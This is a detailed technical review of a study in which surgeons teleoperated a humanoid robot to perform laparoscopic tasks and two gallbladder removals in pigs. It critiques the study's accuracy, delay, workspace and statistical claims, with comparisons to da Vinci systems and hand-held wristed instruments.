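During the pig operations, the port kept moving relative to the robot because the animal was breathing and the robot's base drifted slightly. The software measures everything from the robot's torso, so if the robot shifts by 5 mm, the stored position of the port is 5 mm wrong even though the animal has not moved.

Liang and colleagues do not report how far the ports moved. For scale, *Intraoperative liver deformation and organ motion caused by ventilation, laparotomy, and pneumoperitoneum* reports that a pig's liver moves less than 10 mm with each breath when the abdomen is inflated with gas. The abdominal wall may move by a different amount.

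To prevent unsafe disturbances, the team passed its estimates of the port's position through a temporal filter, which blends each new reading with earlier ones. The team does not specify the type of filter, but a simple one might take 90% of the previous estimate and 10% of the new reading. A false jump of 5 mm would then change the estimate by only 0.5 mm at first, and would move the tip in the worked example by 0.8 mm instead of 8 mm. However, the filter would also respond slowly when the port really moved. Heavy filtering can follow slow drift, but it averages out movement caused by breathing.

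If the software does not track the pig's breathing, the port pushes the shaft from side to side while the robot holds the grip still. In the worked example, moving the port 5 mm sideways would move the tip by 8 mm. The joints in the handle should at least reduce the strain on the abdominal wall by letting the shaft give way.

It is also unclear how the software got new readings during surgery. The team used the markers to locate the ports beforehand, but Liang and colleagues do not state whether the markers stayed in the camera's view afterwards. Engineers may be able to answer these questions from the control code, which Liang (2025) published as *Laparoscopic Humanoid Code*. When the drift became too large for the software to handle, the team stopped to recalibrate.

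### How a mechanical pivot differs

The da Vinci keeps its pivot fixed with a linkage of parallel bars that lets the shaft turn about only one point, just beyond the end of the linkage. A faulty command can still send the tip to the wrong place, but it cannot move the shaft sideways at that point. Rodriguez and colleagues call this safety intrinsic to the mechanism, but note that such linkages are bulky and complex and restrict where the instrument can reach.

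A mechanical pivot, however, stays fixed relative to the robot even if the patient moves. In *Sensorless Remote Center of Motion Misalignment Estimation*, Yang, Al-Zogbi and colleagues (2025) note that staff line up the pivot with the body wall by eye, using a mark on the port, and that breathing or repositioning the patient can later move the two out of line. In their tests with a research da Vinci and artificial tissue, a misalignment of more than 20 mm produced forces that could damage tissue.

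Software can move a pivot point to follow the patient. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that shifts its pivot when the sideways force at the incision passes 5 newtons. When the researchers pushed a practice box sideways, the force rose briefly and then faded, but it stayed high when this function was off. The San Diego team does not describe measuring force at the port, so its software probably could not correct for strain this way.

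Software pivots can also be precise. Rodriguez and colleagues used an industrial robot arm and a formula that gives the arm's required speed without a search. For example, if the instrument tip is 15 cm inside the body and has to move left at 15 mm per second, the shaft must turn at 0.1 radians per second, so a point on the shaft 25 cm outside the port must move right at 25 mm per second. In tests on a model abdomen, animal tissue and live pigs, the shaft stayed within 1 mm of the pivot point that the software had set.

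This result shows that the arm followed its instructions well. It is weaker evidence that the shaft pivoted at the real port, because Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the shaft's position from the arm's own joint readings and compared it with the intended pivot point. An arm could score perfectly on this test even with its pivot in the wrong place. The San Diego system had further sources of error, including a drifting base and a tool that the team had to measure by hand because LivsMed does not publish its dimensions.

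### What the surgeon controlled

The surgeon decided where each tool should go, which way its tip should face, when to open or close its jaws, and when to disconnect the controllers with the pedal. The software calculated the robot's joint angles, filtered the port's position and found a compromise when a target was out of reach. It did not recognise tissue or choose what to cut.

Errors in the port's position could move an instrument tip without any command from the console. The surgeon had to spot these movements on the screen and respond to them. Unexpected instrument behaviour was one reason the team paused operations. During these pauses, the robot held the tools steady while the team checked the system.

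## Bench measurements of reach, delay and accuracy

Before operating on pigs, the San Diego team tested the G1 on the bench. From some port positions, its tools could reach about as much space as a research da Vinci's. The robot's hand moved about 0.16 seconds after the operator's. Its straight lines were nearly straight, but the radius of its circles was off by about a quarter.

### How far the tools could reach

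A tool that pivots at a port moves within a roughly cone-shaped region whose point is at the port. According to design studies cited by Liang and colleagues, a cone 60 to 90 degrees wide that reaches tissue 10 to 20 cm from the port is enough for most keyhole surgery. With a humanoid, the size of the cone depends on where the port is relative to the robot's body, because the arm has to make large matching movements with the handle outside the patient. For example, if 25 cm of the tool is outside the port, tilting the shaft 50 degrees to either side moves the handle across a width of about 38 cm.

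The team calculated the tool's workspace, the region its tip can reach, for a range of port positions. For each port position, software went through a dense grid of possible hand positions and searched for joint angles that would put the robot's hand at each one. It rejected any hand position that would push a joint past its limit or cause a collision. The team then used its model of the arm and tool to calculate where the tip would be for each remaining hand position. Together, these tip positions make up the workspace.

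As a benchmark, the team used the research da Vinci's workspace, which they modelled as a spherical sector. This is a cone with a rounded end, here 100 degrees wide and 20 cm from point to end. Its volume is

V = (2/3) × π × r³ × (1 − cos(half the cone's width)) = (2/3) × π × 20³ × (1 − cos 50°) = 5,985 cm³,

or about 6 litres. The humanoid achieved a comparable volume for only some port positions. At a given height, the volume shrank as the port moved closer to the robot's torso, where the arm has less freedom to move.

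The benchmark is generous, so a port position that misses it may still leave enough room to operate. By the same formula, a 60-degree cone of the same length holds about 2,250 cm³ and a 90-degree cone about 4,900 cm³. Volume is also a crude measure, because it doesn't account for whether the gallbladder lies inside the region or whether the tip can face the right way there. A robot working with both arms also needs two well-placed ports at once.

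Liang and colleagues conclude that surgeons would need to adapt the standard port positions for the humanoid. Moving the robot has a similar effect, since only the port's position relative to the robot matters. In the pig operations, surgeons placed the ports conventionally and the team then adjusted the robot to fit.

The G1's arms are short, but the published comparison with a person overstates the difference. Liang and colleagues give an arm span of about 450 mm, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 m for an adult. Unitree lists the same figure, but it also gives 450 mm as the robot's standing width, so this can hardly be the distance between outstretched hands. If it is the length of one arm, the full span is probably over a metre, still well short of an adult's, as expected for a robot 1.32 m tall.

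Yip told Oitzman that limited reach was probably the main problem. Manual tools need a lot of room, and whoever holds them has to reach over the patient and sometimes into the space of the person alongside. Unitree rates the robot's arm for a load of about 2 or 3 kg, depending on the version, and warns that the limit varies greatly with how far the arm is extended. The robot may therefore be able to reach tissue but not pull on it hard enough.

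### The delay between hand and robot

The robot's hand moved about 156 milliseconds (ms) after the operator's, which the team measured with an external camera running at 120 frames per second. One cycle of the control loop took about 24 ms on the control computer, including about 11 ms to search for the robot's wrist position. Faster calculation could therefore remove only a small part of the delay.

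The other 130 ms or so must come mostly from communication, smoothing of the commands, and the response of the motors and arm. Smoothing can cause a long delay even when it needs almost no computing time, because it holds back each new command. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports filters that took less than 0.01 ms to run but made some movements lag by more than 200 ms.

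The motors' control method can also add delay. Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremControl*, estimated delays from videos of earlier humanoid systems and found that all of those they could measure exceeded 150 ms. They blame a common way of controlling a joint, in which the motor pulls towards a target angle while a damping term resists movement:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × actual speed.

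When the target moves steadily, the joint can keep up only if the pull toward the target balances the damping. The pull requires a gap between the two, so the joint trails the target by a time of k_d ÷ k_p. Xiong and colleagues added the target's speed to the formula, so that the damping mainly resists differences between the joint's speed and the target's. This cut the delay by about 70 ms. Their whole system's delay was about 54 ms on a G1, so 156 ms is not a physical limit of the robot. Liang and colleagues do not describe how they controlled the joints, so the same change might help their system less.

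The San Diego team compares its 156 ms delay with a 150 ms guideline for surgical robots. The 6 ms difference is too small to matter much, because it is shorter than one frame of the 120-frames-per-second recording (8.3 ms). A bigger problem is that the two figures cover different things. The team timed the operator's hand against the robot's, which leaves out the time video takes to travel from the keyhole camera through the computer to the surgeon's headset. Liang and colleagues call the video "low-latency" but give no figure. If it added 50 ms, the surgeon would see the result of a movement after about 206 ms.

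The study behind the guideline, Ichihara and Miura's *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability via brain activity* (2025), did include video delay. Eight students with no surgical experience stitched a virtual bowel on a simulator modelled on the da Vinci. Ichihara and Miura delayed the picture on the screen by 0 to 300 ms and measured activity in a part of the brain that helps coordinate hand and eye. They discarded one student's data because of noise.

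Errors increased as the delay rose from 0 to 100 ms, although brain readings for the dominant hand showed no sign that the students had noticed. Beyond 150 ms, those readings changed. At 200 and 300 ms, many students moved a little, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. Their accuracy stabilised, but the task took longer. Ichihara and Miura therefore treat roughly 150 ms as the point at which people notice a delay and adapt to it. They warn that shorter delays can reduce precision without the surgeon realising.

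The analysis included only seven students, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and experienced surgeons might have a different one. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) cites research that puts the ideal delay below 200 ms but finds that even 50 ms can affect performance. Under any of these guidelines, the humanoid's delay is probably long enough to make fine work harder. Operating over a long distance would add network delay.

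The same laboratory has since reported a much shorter delay. In *DASH*, Wickenhiser, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the G1's hand-held tools with da Vinci instruments, using an adapter whose motors drive the instrument's wrist directly. They measured a delay of about 20 ± 16 ms in a similar camera test. This average is shorter than the 24 ms that the earlier control loop took by itself, so the new instruments alone probably don't explain the improvement. The software may also have become faster, or the test may have timed only the instrument's wrist and not the slower arm.

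### Tracing lines and circles

To test accuracy, the team attached a reflective marker to the tool tip and tracked it with OptiTrack, a camera system that locates such markers in three dimensions. The robot had to trace 100 mm straight lines and circles 80 mm across while keeping the shaft on its pivot. It traced each shape three times.

Liang and colleagues fitted an ideal line or circle to each recorded path and measured how far the path deviated from it. Comparing each recorded position with the commanded position would have been preferable, but this required the exact position of the tracking cameras relative to the robot, and measuring that would have introduced further errors.

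They report these deviations as a root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared deviation. Squaring gives more weight to large misses, so deviations of 1, 1 and 4 mm have an RMS of about 2.4 mm, compared with an ordinary average of 2 mm.

For a line, the fit starts from the average of all the recorded positions, μ. A method called principal component analysis then finds the direction v in which the positions are most spread out. The fitted line runs through μ in that direction, and the deviation of a recorded position p is its shortest distance from the line:

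d = |(p − μ) − ((p − μ) · v) × v|.

The term after the second minus sign is how far p lies along the line from μ, so subtracting it leaves only p's sideways offset from the line.

The recorded paths deviated by 1.30 mm RMS from straight lines fitted to them. This measures only straightness, so a perfectly straight path would score zero even if it were 20 mm from the right place or pointed 10 degrees in the wrong direction. The paths were also about 6 mm too short, at about 94 mm, but this does not affect the score.

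For a circle, the software uses the same method to find the plane that best fits the recorded positions and flattens the path onto it. It then searches for the centre that brings the path closest to a circle with the intended radius of 40 mm. The score therefore accounts for errors in a circle's size but not in a line's length.

| Measurement | RMS deviation, three trials | Errors that do not affect the score |
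|---|---|---|
| Straightness of the lines | 1.30 ± 0.03 mm | Wrong position, direction or length |
| Distance from the circle's intended radius | 10.40 ± 1.32 mm | Wrong position or tilt |
| Distance of the circle from its own flat plane | 1.23 ± 0.14 mm | Wrong position or tilt |

The circles' radial deviation is 26% of the radius, or about 10 mm. A perfect circle with a radius of about 30 or 50 mm would give the same deviation, as would an oval roughly 110 mm long and 50 mm wide. If the circles had only shrunk by 6%, as the lines did, the deviation would have been 2.4 mm.

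Liang and colleagues conclude that the humanoid can follow lines to within about a millimetre but is less accurate on curves. The circles were certainly poor, but the difference is partly due to the scoring, which leaves out the length of the lines. The lines would look worse if it were included.

### Where the errors came from

Liang and colleagues mainly blame the model that converts tip positions into wrist positions, because it uses tool dimensions measured by hand and magnifies errors in locating the port. A wrong dimension could, for example, shorten a line. Suppose 25 cm of the tool is outside the port and 15 cm is inside, but the inside length is entered in the software as 16 cm. The software then calculates that the tip moves 0.64 mm for every millimetre the handle moves sideways, when it actually moves 0.60 mm. To draw a 100 mm line, the software moves the handle 156 mm, and the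 tip travels only 94 mm. An error of 1 cm in the inside length would therefore be enough to explain the missing 6 mm, though the team has not shown that this was the cause.

Such errors are the same each time, so better measurements can correct them. The straightness scores varied by only 0.03 mm between trials, which fits a constant error better than random shaking. Liang and colleagues suggest using open-source instruments with known dimensions and locating the port more accurately.

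Tags on the da Vinci instruments let the software load the right dimensions for each tool, which addresses the first problem. Wickenhiser and colleagues also report better control of the pivot. But when they repeated the 80 mm circle, the path strayed from its plane by 1.50 mm, compared with 1.23 mm in the earlier test, so the hand-held tool was probably not the main cause of the out-of-plane error.

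### The dispute over precision

These measurements do not support Liu's statement that a procedure through the humanoid is "just as precise" as one through a dedicated surgical robot. They fit better with Yip's view that the humanoid will not match a da Vinci's accuracy.

Liang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 1 mm for clinical robots after calibration. Their source, *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2020), measured the actual positions of the two models' instrument tips. The newer Xi can achieve an average error below 1 mm. The older Si was accurate only if nobody moved the joints that staff use to position its arms.

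The humanoid's 1.30 mm can't be compared directly with the da Vinci's 1 mm, because the humanoid figure measures only straightness, while the da Vinci figure measures absolute position, the distance between where the tip is and where it should be. A tip that stayed within 1 mm of its target would draw a 100 mm line with a length error of at most 2 mm, and a circle with a radial deviation of at most 1 mm. The humanoid's lines were about 6 mm short, and its circles deviated by more than 10 mm.

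Even an old da Vinci is more accurate than that. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of errors of up to 1.02 mm between the tip position that a research da Vinci calculates and the true one. These errors arise because cables stretch, parts wear, and the shaft bends or shifts inside the port. The San Diego team doesn't report running the same lines and circles on a da Vinci with the same tracking cameras, which would have made the comparison firmer.

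Liu may have meant that a surgeon can get an equally good result with either machine. This is more plausible, because the surgeon watches the tip and corrects it. If the tip stops after 94 mm, the surgeon keeps moving. Ferguson and colleagues note that a teleoperated robot has to faithfully reproduce changes in the surgeon's hand position but does not need absolute accuracy. Surgeons also work mostly in short strokes. If the error shrinks in proportion to the movement, a 26% error on a 5 mm stroke is only 1.3 mm. Still, two pig operations without a da Vinci for comparison cannot show that the results are equally good.

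Correcting errors by eye takes time and attention. Human reaction time is roughly 200 ms, according to Xiong and colleagues, and the humanoid adds another 156 ms before its hand moves. A tip moving at 20 mm per second therefore travels at least 7 mm between an error appearing on the screen and the correction beginning. To keep this distance to 1 mm, the surgeon would have to move the tip at less than 3 mm per second. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay and the motion errors together require more skill from the operator.

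The surgeon relies on the camera to correct errors, so cannot do this reliably when blood or tissue hides the tool tip. Cui and colleagues note that people can compensate for a slight mismatch between hand and tool but automated systems cannot, so a humanoid operating without a surgeon would need either much better absolute accuracy or its own way to track the tip and correct its position.

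## Practice tasks compared across humanoid, da Vinci and hand-held tools

Practice tasks show how well people can work around the humanoid's delay and motion errors. Liang and colleagues had surgeons and novices move rubber rings and small blocks with the humanoid, a da Vinci, and hand-held wristed instruments. In the ring task, participants made about as few errors on the humanoid as on an old research da Vinci, but took much longer on the humanoid. In the block task, participants were nearly five times as fast on a current da Vinci as on the humanoid. Participants made the most errors with the hand-held instruments in both tasks, but they had only about five minutes to get used to those instruments.

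As in *LapSurgie*, the earlier study by Liang and colleagues, each participant used all three systems in random order after about five minutes of practice on each. This let the team compare each person's results across systems. Timing started when an instrument first touched an object. The humanoid's instruments and the hand-held ones passed through the fixed ports of a practice box.

### The ring task

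Twelve novices and six surgeons did the ring task, which compared the humanoid with the research da Vinci. The layout and penalties were the same as in *LapSurgie*. For example, a trial with one failed pick-up (2 points) and one collision (3 points) scored 5 penalty points, close to the average on either robot.

| Group | System | Penalty points per trial | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (18) | Hand-held instruments | 7.03 | 64.2 |
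| | Humanoid | 4.53 | 74.7 |
| | Research da Vinci | 4.59 | 43.0 |
| Novices (12) | Hand-held instruments | 7.91 | 75.4 |
| | Humanoid | 5.49 | 89.2 |
| | Research da Vinci | 5.00 | 45.4 |
| Surgeons (6) | Hand-held instruments | 5.26 | 41.8 |
| | Humanoid | 2.61 | 45.5 |
| | Research da Vinci | 3.77 | 38.3 |

The average penalties on the two robots differ by only 0.06 points (p = 0.922). This does not show that the robots perform equally well, because with 18 people whose results varied widely, the test could easily miss a real difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 points either way, so the humanoid could plausibly be more than a quarter better or worse than the research da Vinci. To show that two systems are equivalent, researchers normally decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that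 limit. Liang and colleagues do not report setting a limit, and the interval is too wide to support a claim of equivalence with a limit of 1 point.

As in *LapSurgie*, the tie also depends on the penalty for collisions, because participants averaged 7.4 collisions with the research da Vinci and 3.3 with the humanoid. Each collision added 3 points, which is reasonable, but 2 or 4 would also be reasonable. The humanoid's total would be about 12% higher than the research da Vinci's with a 2-point penalty and about 12% lower with a 4-point penalty.

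The humanoid's advantage over the hand-held instruments is better supported. Participants averaged 2.5 fewer penalty points with the humanoid (p = 0.014), but this result depends on pooling the two groups, because the p-value for novices alone is 0.091. The humanoid and the hand-held instruments did not clearly differ in speed (p = 0.194), while the research da Vinci was clearly faster than the humanoid.

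Compared with the research da Vinci, surgeons took 19% longer on the humanoid and novices took nearly twice as long. The surgeons made their fewest errors on the humanoid, but only six surgeons took part, so the 1.16-point gap between the two robots could be due to chance.

It is unclear how many trials these averages cover. Liang and colleagues state that each participant did six, but the published error counts add up to about 34 penalty points per person on the humanoid, which at 4.53 points per trial implies about 7.5 trials. If the novices did eight trials, as in *LapSurgie*, and the surgeons did six, the average would be 7.3 trials per person. This would also explain why the two papers report identical novice results but different numbers of trials.

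### The peg task

The harder task, peg transfer, comes from the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), a US programme for teaching and testing keyhole skills. It uses a board with twelve pegs and six small blocks. The participant lifts each block with one instrument, passes it to the other in mid-air and puts it on a peg on the opposite side. Once all six have crossed, the participant moves them back, making twelve transfers in all. The team had eight junior and five senior surgeons take part, and compared the humanoid with a da Vinci Xi, a commercial surgical robot. Dropped blocks, collisions and failed pick-ups counted as errors.

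| Group | System | Time (seconds) | Errors | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hand-held instruments | 878 | 17.5 | 70.5 |
| | Humanoid | 560 | 6.3 | 85.4 |
| | da Vinci Xi | 118 | 1.3 | 97.7 |
| Junior surgeons | Hand-held instruments | 1,234 | 24.8 | 57.9 |
| | Humanoid | 765 | 8.7 | 79.5 |
| | da Vinci Xi | 147 | 1.6 | 96.9 |
| Senior surgeons | Hand-held instruments | 450 | 8.6 | 85.6 |
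| | Humanoid | 273 | 2.8 | 93.6 |
| | da Vinci Xi | 78 | 1.0 | 98.7 |

The da Vinci's lead over the humanoid is far larger in the peg task than in the ring task. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the Xi being a more mature machine than the research da Vinci, and a rough calculation supports them. With the humanoid, surgeons took about 23 seconds per ring and senior surgeons took about 23 seconds per block. The da Vinci times were 19 seconds per ring on the research machine and 6.5 seconds per block on the Xi. Rings and blocks handle differently and the groups may not have been the same people, but the humanoid seems to have been about as fast in both tasks, while the Xi was much faster than the research da Vinci.

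The senior surgeons probably also had an advantage on the Xi that five minutes of practice could not offset. Liang and colleagues suggest that the senior surgeons did better because they had more experience of both robotic and manual surgery. Nobody had years of experience with the humanoid, so practice might narrow the gap, but it would not remove the delay. Participants again complained about the delay and the robot's limited reach.

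Across both groups combined, participants were faster (p = 0.021) and made fewer errors (p = 0.00098) with the humanoid than with the hand-held instruments. For the senior surgeons alone, neither difference was statistically significant. Their average time was 177 seconds shorter with the humanoid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 557 seconds shorter to 203 seconds longer. Times with the humanoid also varied widely across the whole group. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 596 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very slow participants must have pulled the average up.

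### How many surgeons the results cover

The paper reports 13 surgeons, but its published averages imply that the results cover 12 people on the two robots and 11 with the hand-held instruments. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The average for everyone should equal the averages for junior and senior surgeons weighted by the size of each group. For the hand-held instruments, eight juniors and five seniors would give

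(8 × 1,234.2 + 5 × 450.2) ÷ 13 = 932.7 seconds,

but the published average is 877.8. Six juniors and five seniors give exactly that:

(6 × 1,234.2 + 5 × 450.2) ÷ 11 = 877.8 seconds.

The same check gives seven juniors and five seniors for both the humanoid and the da Vinci.

The p-values support the same conclusion. Many of them come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two systems by size and checks how strongly they favour one system. The p-value is lowest when every difference favours the same system. For n pairs, this minimum is 2 ÷ 2ⁿ, because there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of directions and two of them are entirely one-sided. The lowest p-value in the peg task is 0.000977, which is the minimum for 11 pairs (2 ÷ 2¹¹). The minimum for 13 pairs is 0.000244. If there were 11 pairs, every surgeon in the comparison made fewer errors with the humanoid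 than by hand.

With five senior surgeons, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. The paper reports 0.062 for their times on the da Vinci and the humanoid, which means all five were faster on the da Vinci.

Liang and colleagues mention "valid trials" but do not explain why some results are missing. If two junior surgeons gave up on the hand-held instruments, the published average makes those instruments look better than they were. If the team lost a recording, the average could make them look either better or worse.

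### The balanced score

The usual FLS formula for this task, as given in *Transference of skills in robotic vs. laparoscopic simulation*, starts at 300, subtracts the time in seconds, and takes off another 10 points for each block that the participant drops out of view or fails to transfer. The exercise has a time limit of 300 seconds. Many San Diego trials with the humanoid and the hand-held instruments ran past it and would have scored below zero, so the team devised a balanced score from 0 to 100:

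t′ = (t − shortest time) ÷ (longest time − shortest time)

e′ = (e − fewest errors) ÷ (most errors − fewest errors)

score = 100 × (1 − (0.5 × t′ + 0.5 × e′))

Here t is the time and e is the number of errors, each rescaled so that the best result in the study is 0 and the worst is 1. Liang and colleagues define e as the number of dropped blocks, but the published scores match the formula only if e counts all errors.

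The paper does not list the best and worst results, but the group averages imply that times ranged from about 51 to 2,690 seconds and errors from 0 to 63. For the senior surgeons on the humanoid, the scaled time t′ is (273 − 51) ÷ (2,690 − 51) = 0.084, and the scaled error count e′ is 2.8 ÷ 63 = 0.044. Weighting each by half gives a score of 100 × (1 − (0.042 + 0.022)) = 93.6, which matches the published figure.

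The times and error counts are much more informative than the balanced score. The slowest trial took about 45 minutes, which stretches the score's scale so far that large differences between competent performances almost disappear. The senior surgeons took three and a half times as long on the humanoid as on the da Vinci, yet their scores were 93.6 and 98.7, respectively. Under the usual formula, their average performance would score at most 27 on the humanoid and more than 210 on the da Vinci.

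### What "better than manual" means

The hand-held instruments in these tests were wristed ArtiSential tools, the same type that the robot held. Most keyhole surgeons learn with straight instruments, and with those the peg task normally takes about 90 seconds or less. *Data based self study guidelines for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery examination* (Cassera, Zheng and Swanstrom) reports an average of 84 seconds in the tests of 1,048 final-year surgical residents in the US in 2010. SAGES's *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014) sets a target of 48 seconds, the average of two experts. *Initial adaptation and surgical performance of the hinotori™ robotic system* (Iwabuchi, Okata and colleagues, 2025) tested ten paediatric surgeons in a box the size of a baby's abdomen, and even there the median scores imply no more than about 126 seconds per round.

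The San Diego senior surgeons averaged 450 seconds with hand-held tools, which was slower than the beginners in *Learning curve of surgical novices using the single-port platform SymphonX*. Students in that study who used conventional keyhole instruments averaged 299 seconds on their first attempt at a peg transfer task and 208 seconds on their third.

In a randomised trial in Dresden, *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*, Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues (2026) trained 53 medical students on the peg task with either straight or ArtiSential instruments. Each student had three half-hour practice sessions, then took a test with both kinds of instrument.

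| Training | Instrument in the test | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight instruments | Straight | 83 |
| Straight instruments | ArtiSential | 413 |
| ArtiSential | ArtiSential | 167 |

Students who had trained only with straight instruments took 413 seconds when they switched to ArtiSential, about four or five times as long as students who trained and tested with straight instruments. The paper gives the second group's time as 83 seconds, except in one passage that gives 109, but the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. The San Diego surgeons were probably in a similar position to the students who switched, with experience of straight instruments but little practice on wristed ones, and the senior surgeons took a similar time, 450 seconds.

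Five minutes is far too little to overcome this. The average participant needed nearly 15 minutes to finish one round of the peg task with the hand-held instruments. In *Comparative study of proficiency improvement in ArtiSential®*, Rho, Choi and colleagues (2025) timed 18 surgeons on their first three attempts at a longer peg course with the same type of tool. Those who had done fewer than 50 keyhole operations improved from 1,023 to 484 seconds, and those who had done more than 100 improved from 273 to 189. A test after brief practice therefore measures people while they are still improving quickly. SAGES reports that complete novices need an average of 57 repetitions to become proficient at the peg task with standard instruments.

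Studies disagree about whether wristed tools remain slower once people have learned to use them. Yun and Lee (2025), in *Early-phase laparoscopic skill acquisition in veterinary students*, found that students improved more at peg transfer over five attempts with conventional instruments than with the wristed ArtiSential. But *The Artisential® Articulated Laparoscopic Forceps*, a 2021 study, reports that after eight hours of training, people at every skill level were faster with the wristed tool than with a straight one. If the 2021 finding is right, the San Diego surgeons did poorly by hand mostly because they were unfamiliar with the instrument, and their results are weak evidence of its quality.

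The baseline is still defensible for isolating what the robot, console and software add, because it uses the same type of instrument without them. A surgeon with almost no training can use an ArtiSential tool more accurately through the humanoid than by hand, probably because the software works out the awkward combination of arm and wrist movements.

The comparison does not show that the humanoid is better than ordinary keyhole surgery. On this task, the senior surgeons took more than three times as long with the humanoid as the average US resident takes with straight instruments. The da Vinci results also suggest that the hand-held tools were a poor stand-in for ordinary instruments. Participants were more than seven times as fast on the da Vinci as with the hand-held tools, but other studies of surgical robots do not find such an advantage. Iwabuchi and colleagues found no significant difference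 in peg scores between a dedicated robot and ordinary instruments. *Comparison of precision and speed in laparoscopic and robot-assisted surgical task performance* (Zihni, Gerull and colleagues, 2018) found that 12 expert keyhole surgeons with no robotic experience were slower on the robot, though they made slightly fewer errors in the peg task. A fourth condition with straight instruments would have allowed a direct comparison with normal practice, and the humanoid would probably have been much slower.

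### Workload

The five senior surgeons also rated how demanding each system was. The averages below appear to be on a ten-point scale. Lower scores are better, except for performance.

| Rating | da Vinci Xi | Humanoid | Hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.0 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Physical demand | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Time pressure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Performance | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
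| Effort | 2.2 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Frustration | 1.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

The humanoid falls roughly halfway between the da Vinci and hand-held tools on every measure. Its ratings for mental demand and effort are more than double the da Vinci's, as one would expect if the surgeon has to keep correcting the robot's errors by eye.

The very high workload ratings for the hand-held instruments have the same problem as the times. In the Dresden trial, students trained on straight instruments had a median workload score of 42 with those tools and 131 when they switched to ArtiSential. Students trained on ArtiSential scored 56 with it. Most of the extra strain therefore came from using an unfamiliar tool, and the San Diego ratings are not evidence that a humanoid is less tiring than the instruments surgeons normally use.

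### From the practice box to the operating room

The results suggest that surgical experience carries over to the humanoid. In the ring task on the humanoid, the surgeons incurred fewer than half as many penalty points as the novices and took about half as long, after the same five minutes of practice. It is hard to tell which kind of experience helped, because surgeons who had used a da Vinci may simply have found the hand controllers familiar.

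Other studies of such transfer have had mixed results. *Transfer of open and laparoscopic skills to robotic surgery*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people with keyhole experience did better at robotic stitching, and another in which novices beat experts at threading a ring. *Assessing effectiveness and skill transferability in multi-platform simulated training* found only three studies that compared the same task on different surgical robots. One found no significant difference in the time people needed to become proficient when they moved between the da Vinci and another dedicated robot, the Hugo. Nobody has reported how long a da Vinci surgeon needs to become proficient on a humanoid.

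Success in a practice box is some indication of skill in the operating room. Yun and Lee cite a study of 40 surgical trainees in which FLS scores correlated strongly with ratings of their performance during operations (r = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). But that study compared people, and the FLS test also includes cutting and stitching. A trainee who moves blocks well is likely to handle tissue well because both tasks depend on the same hands and judgement, but a robot that moves blocks well might still be too weak to hold back a liver.

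Neither San Diego task measured force. A rubber ring or a block survives a hard squeeze that could tear a gallbladder, and the person squeezing it loses no points. *Beyond task time* (2014) tested 98 people on FLS tasks with instruments that recorded their grip. Their scores correlated almost perfectly with their times, but peak grasping force was unrelated to either, so a fast, high-scoring performance can still be rough. Researchers can add force sensors to practice boxes. In Dresden, a sensor under the pegboard showed that peak force rose from about 1.8 to 2.8 newtons when students switched from straight to ArtiSential instruments. A similar sensor would have shown whether the humanoid pushed harder than a da Vinci, which would have been useful to know before operating on an animal.

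The tasks involved no bleeding and no moving ports, so they also could not test how well surgeons correct the robot's errors in those conditions. There were far too few trials to detect rare but dangerous faults. If the robot made a sudden, harmful movement in 1% of runs, there would still be an 89% chance of seeing none in 12 runs.

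## The two operations on live pigs

The San Diego team completed both gallbladder removals without switching to ordinary surgery. A surgeon controlled the humanoid to dissect around the duct and artery and peel the gallbladder off the liver, while people placed the ports, applied the clips and did most of the assisting. The second operation went faster than the first, but some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly. In both operations, the team had to stop repeatedly to recalibrate or move the robot.

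### Setting up

The operations took place in the university's surgical simulation centre, which has fully equipped operating rooms. A veterinarian anaesthetised each pig and monitored it throughout, and the centre's staff helped with sterile preparation and draping. Surgeons then placed three 5 mm ports and one 12 mm port in the arrangement they would use to remove a gallbladder with a dedicated surgical robot.

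The team attached marker boards to the ports so that the camera in the robot's head could locate them. The team then placed the robot at the bedside, and surgeons and engineers adjusted it and its instruments by trial and error until the arms could move far enough. Liang and colleagues do not report how long this took, or whether the robot walked to the table or people carried it there.

The team also put the robot in a harness as a precaution. Liang and colleagues state that the system did not need it to work, which is probably true of the arms and software. But a two-legged robot can fall, and a fall with two instruments inside an abdomen could be disastrous. Because the robot was harnessed, the operations provide no evidence that a G1 can safely stand unsupported at an operating table. The cadaver study at Johns Hopkins doesn't either, because that group secured its robot to a chair.

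The team decided in advance to convert to conventional surgery if the pig's circulation became unstable, if a poor view or too little room made it unsafe for the surgeon to continue, or if the robot's technical limits prevented safe completion. Setting these rules beforehand makes the claim of two completed operations more credible, since the team could not redefine failure afterwards. However, the rules included no time limit, so the team could stop to recalibrate any number of times and still count the operation as a success.

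### Who did each step

One senior surgeon worked at the console in both operations. The bedside assistant was either another senior surgeon or a clinical fellow, a qualified surgeon in further specialist training.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Anaesthesia and monitoring | Veterinarian |
| Sterile preparation and draping | Helped by simulation centre staff |
| Opening the abdomen and placing the ports | Senior surgeons and clinical fellows |
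| Positioning and calibrating the robot | Surgeons and engineers |
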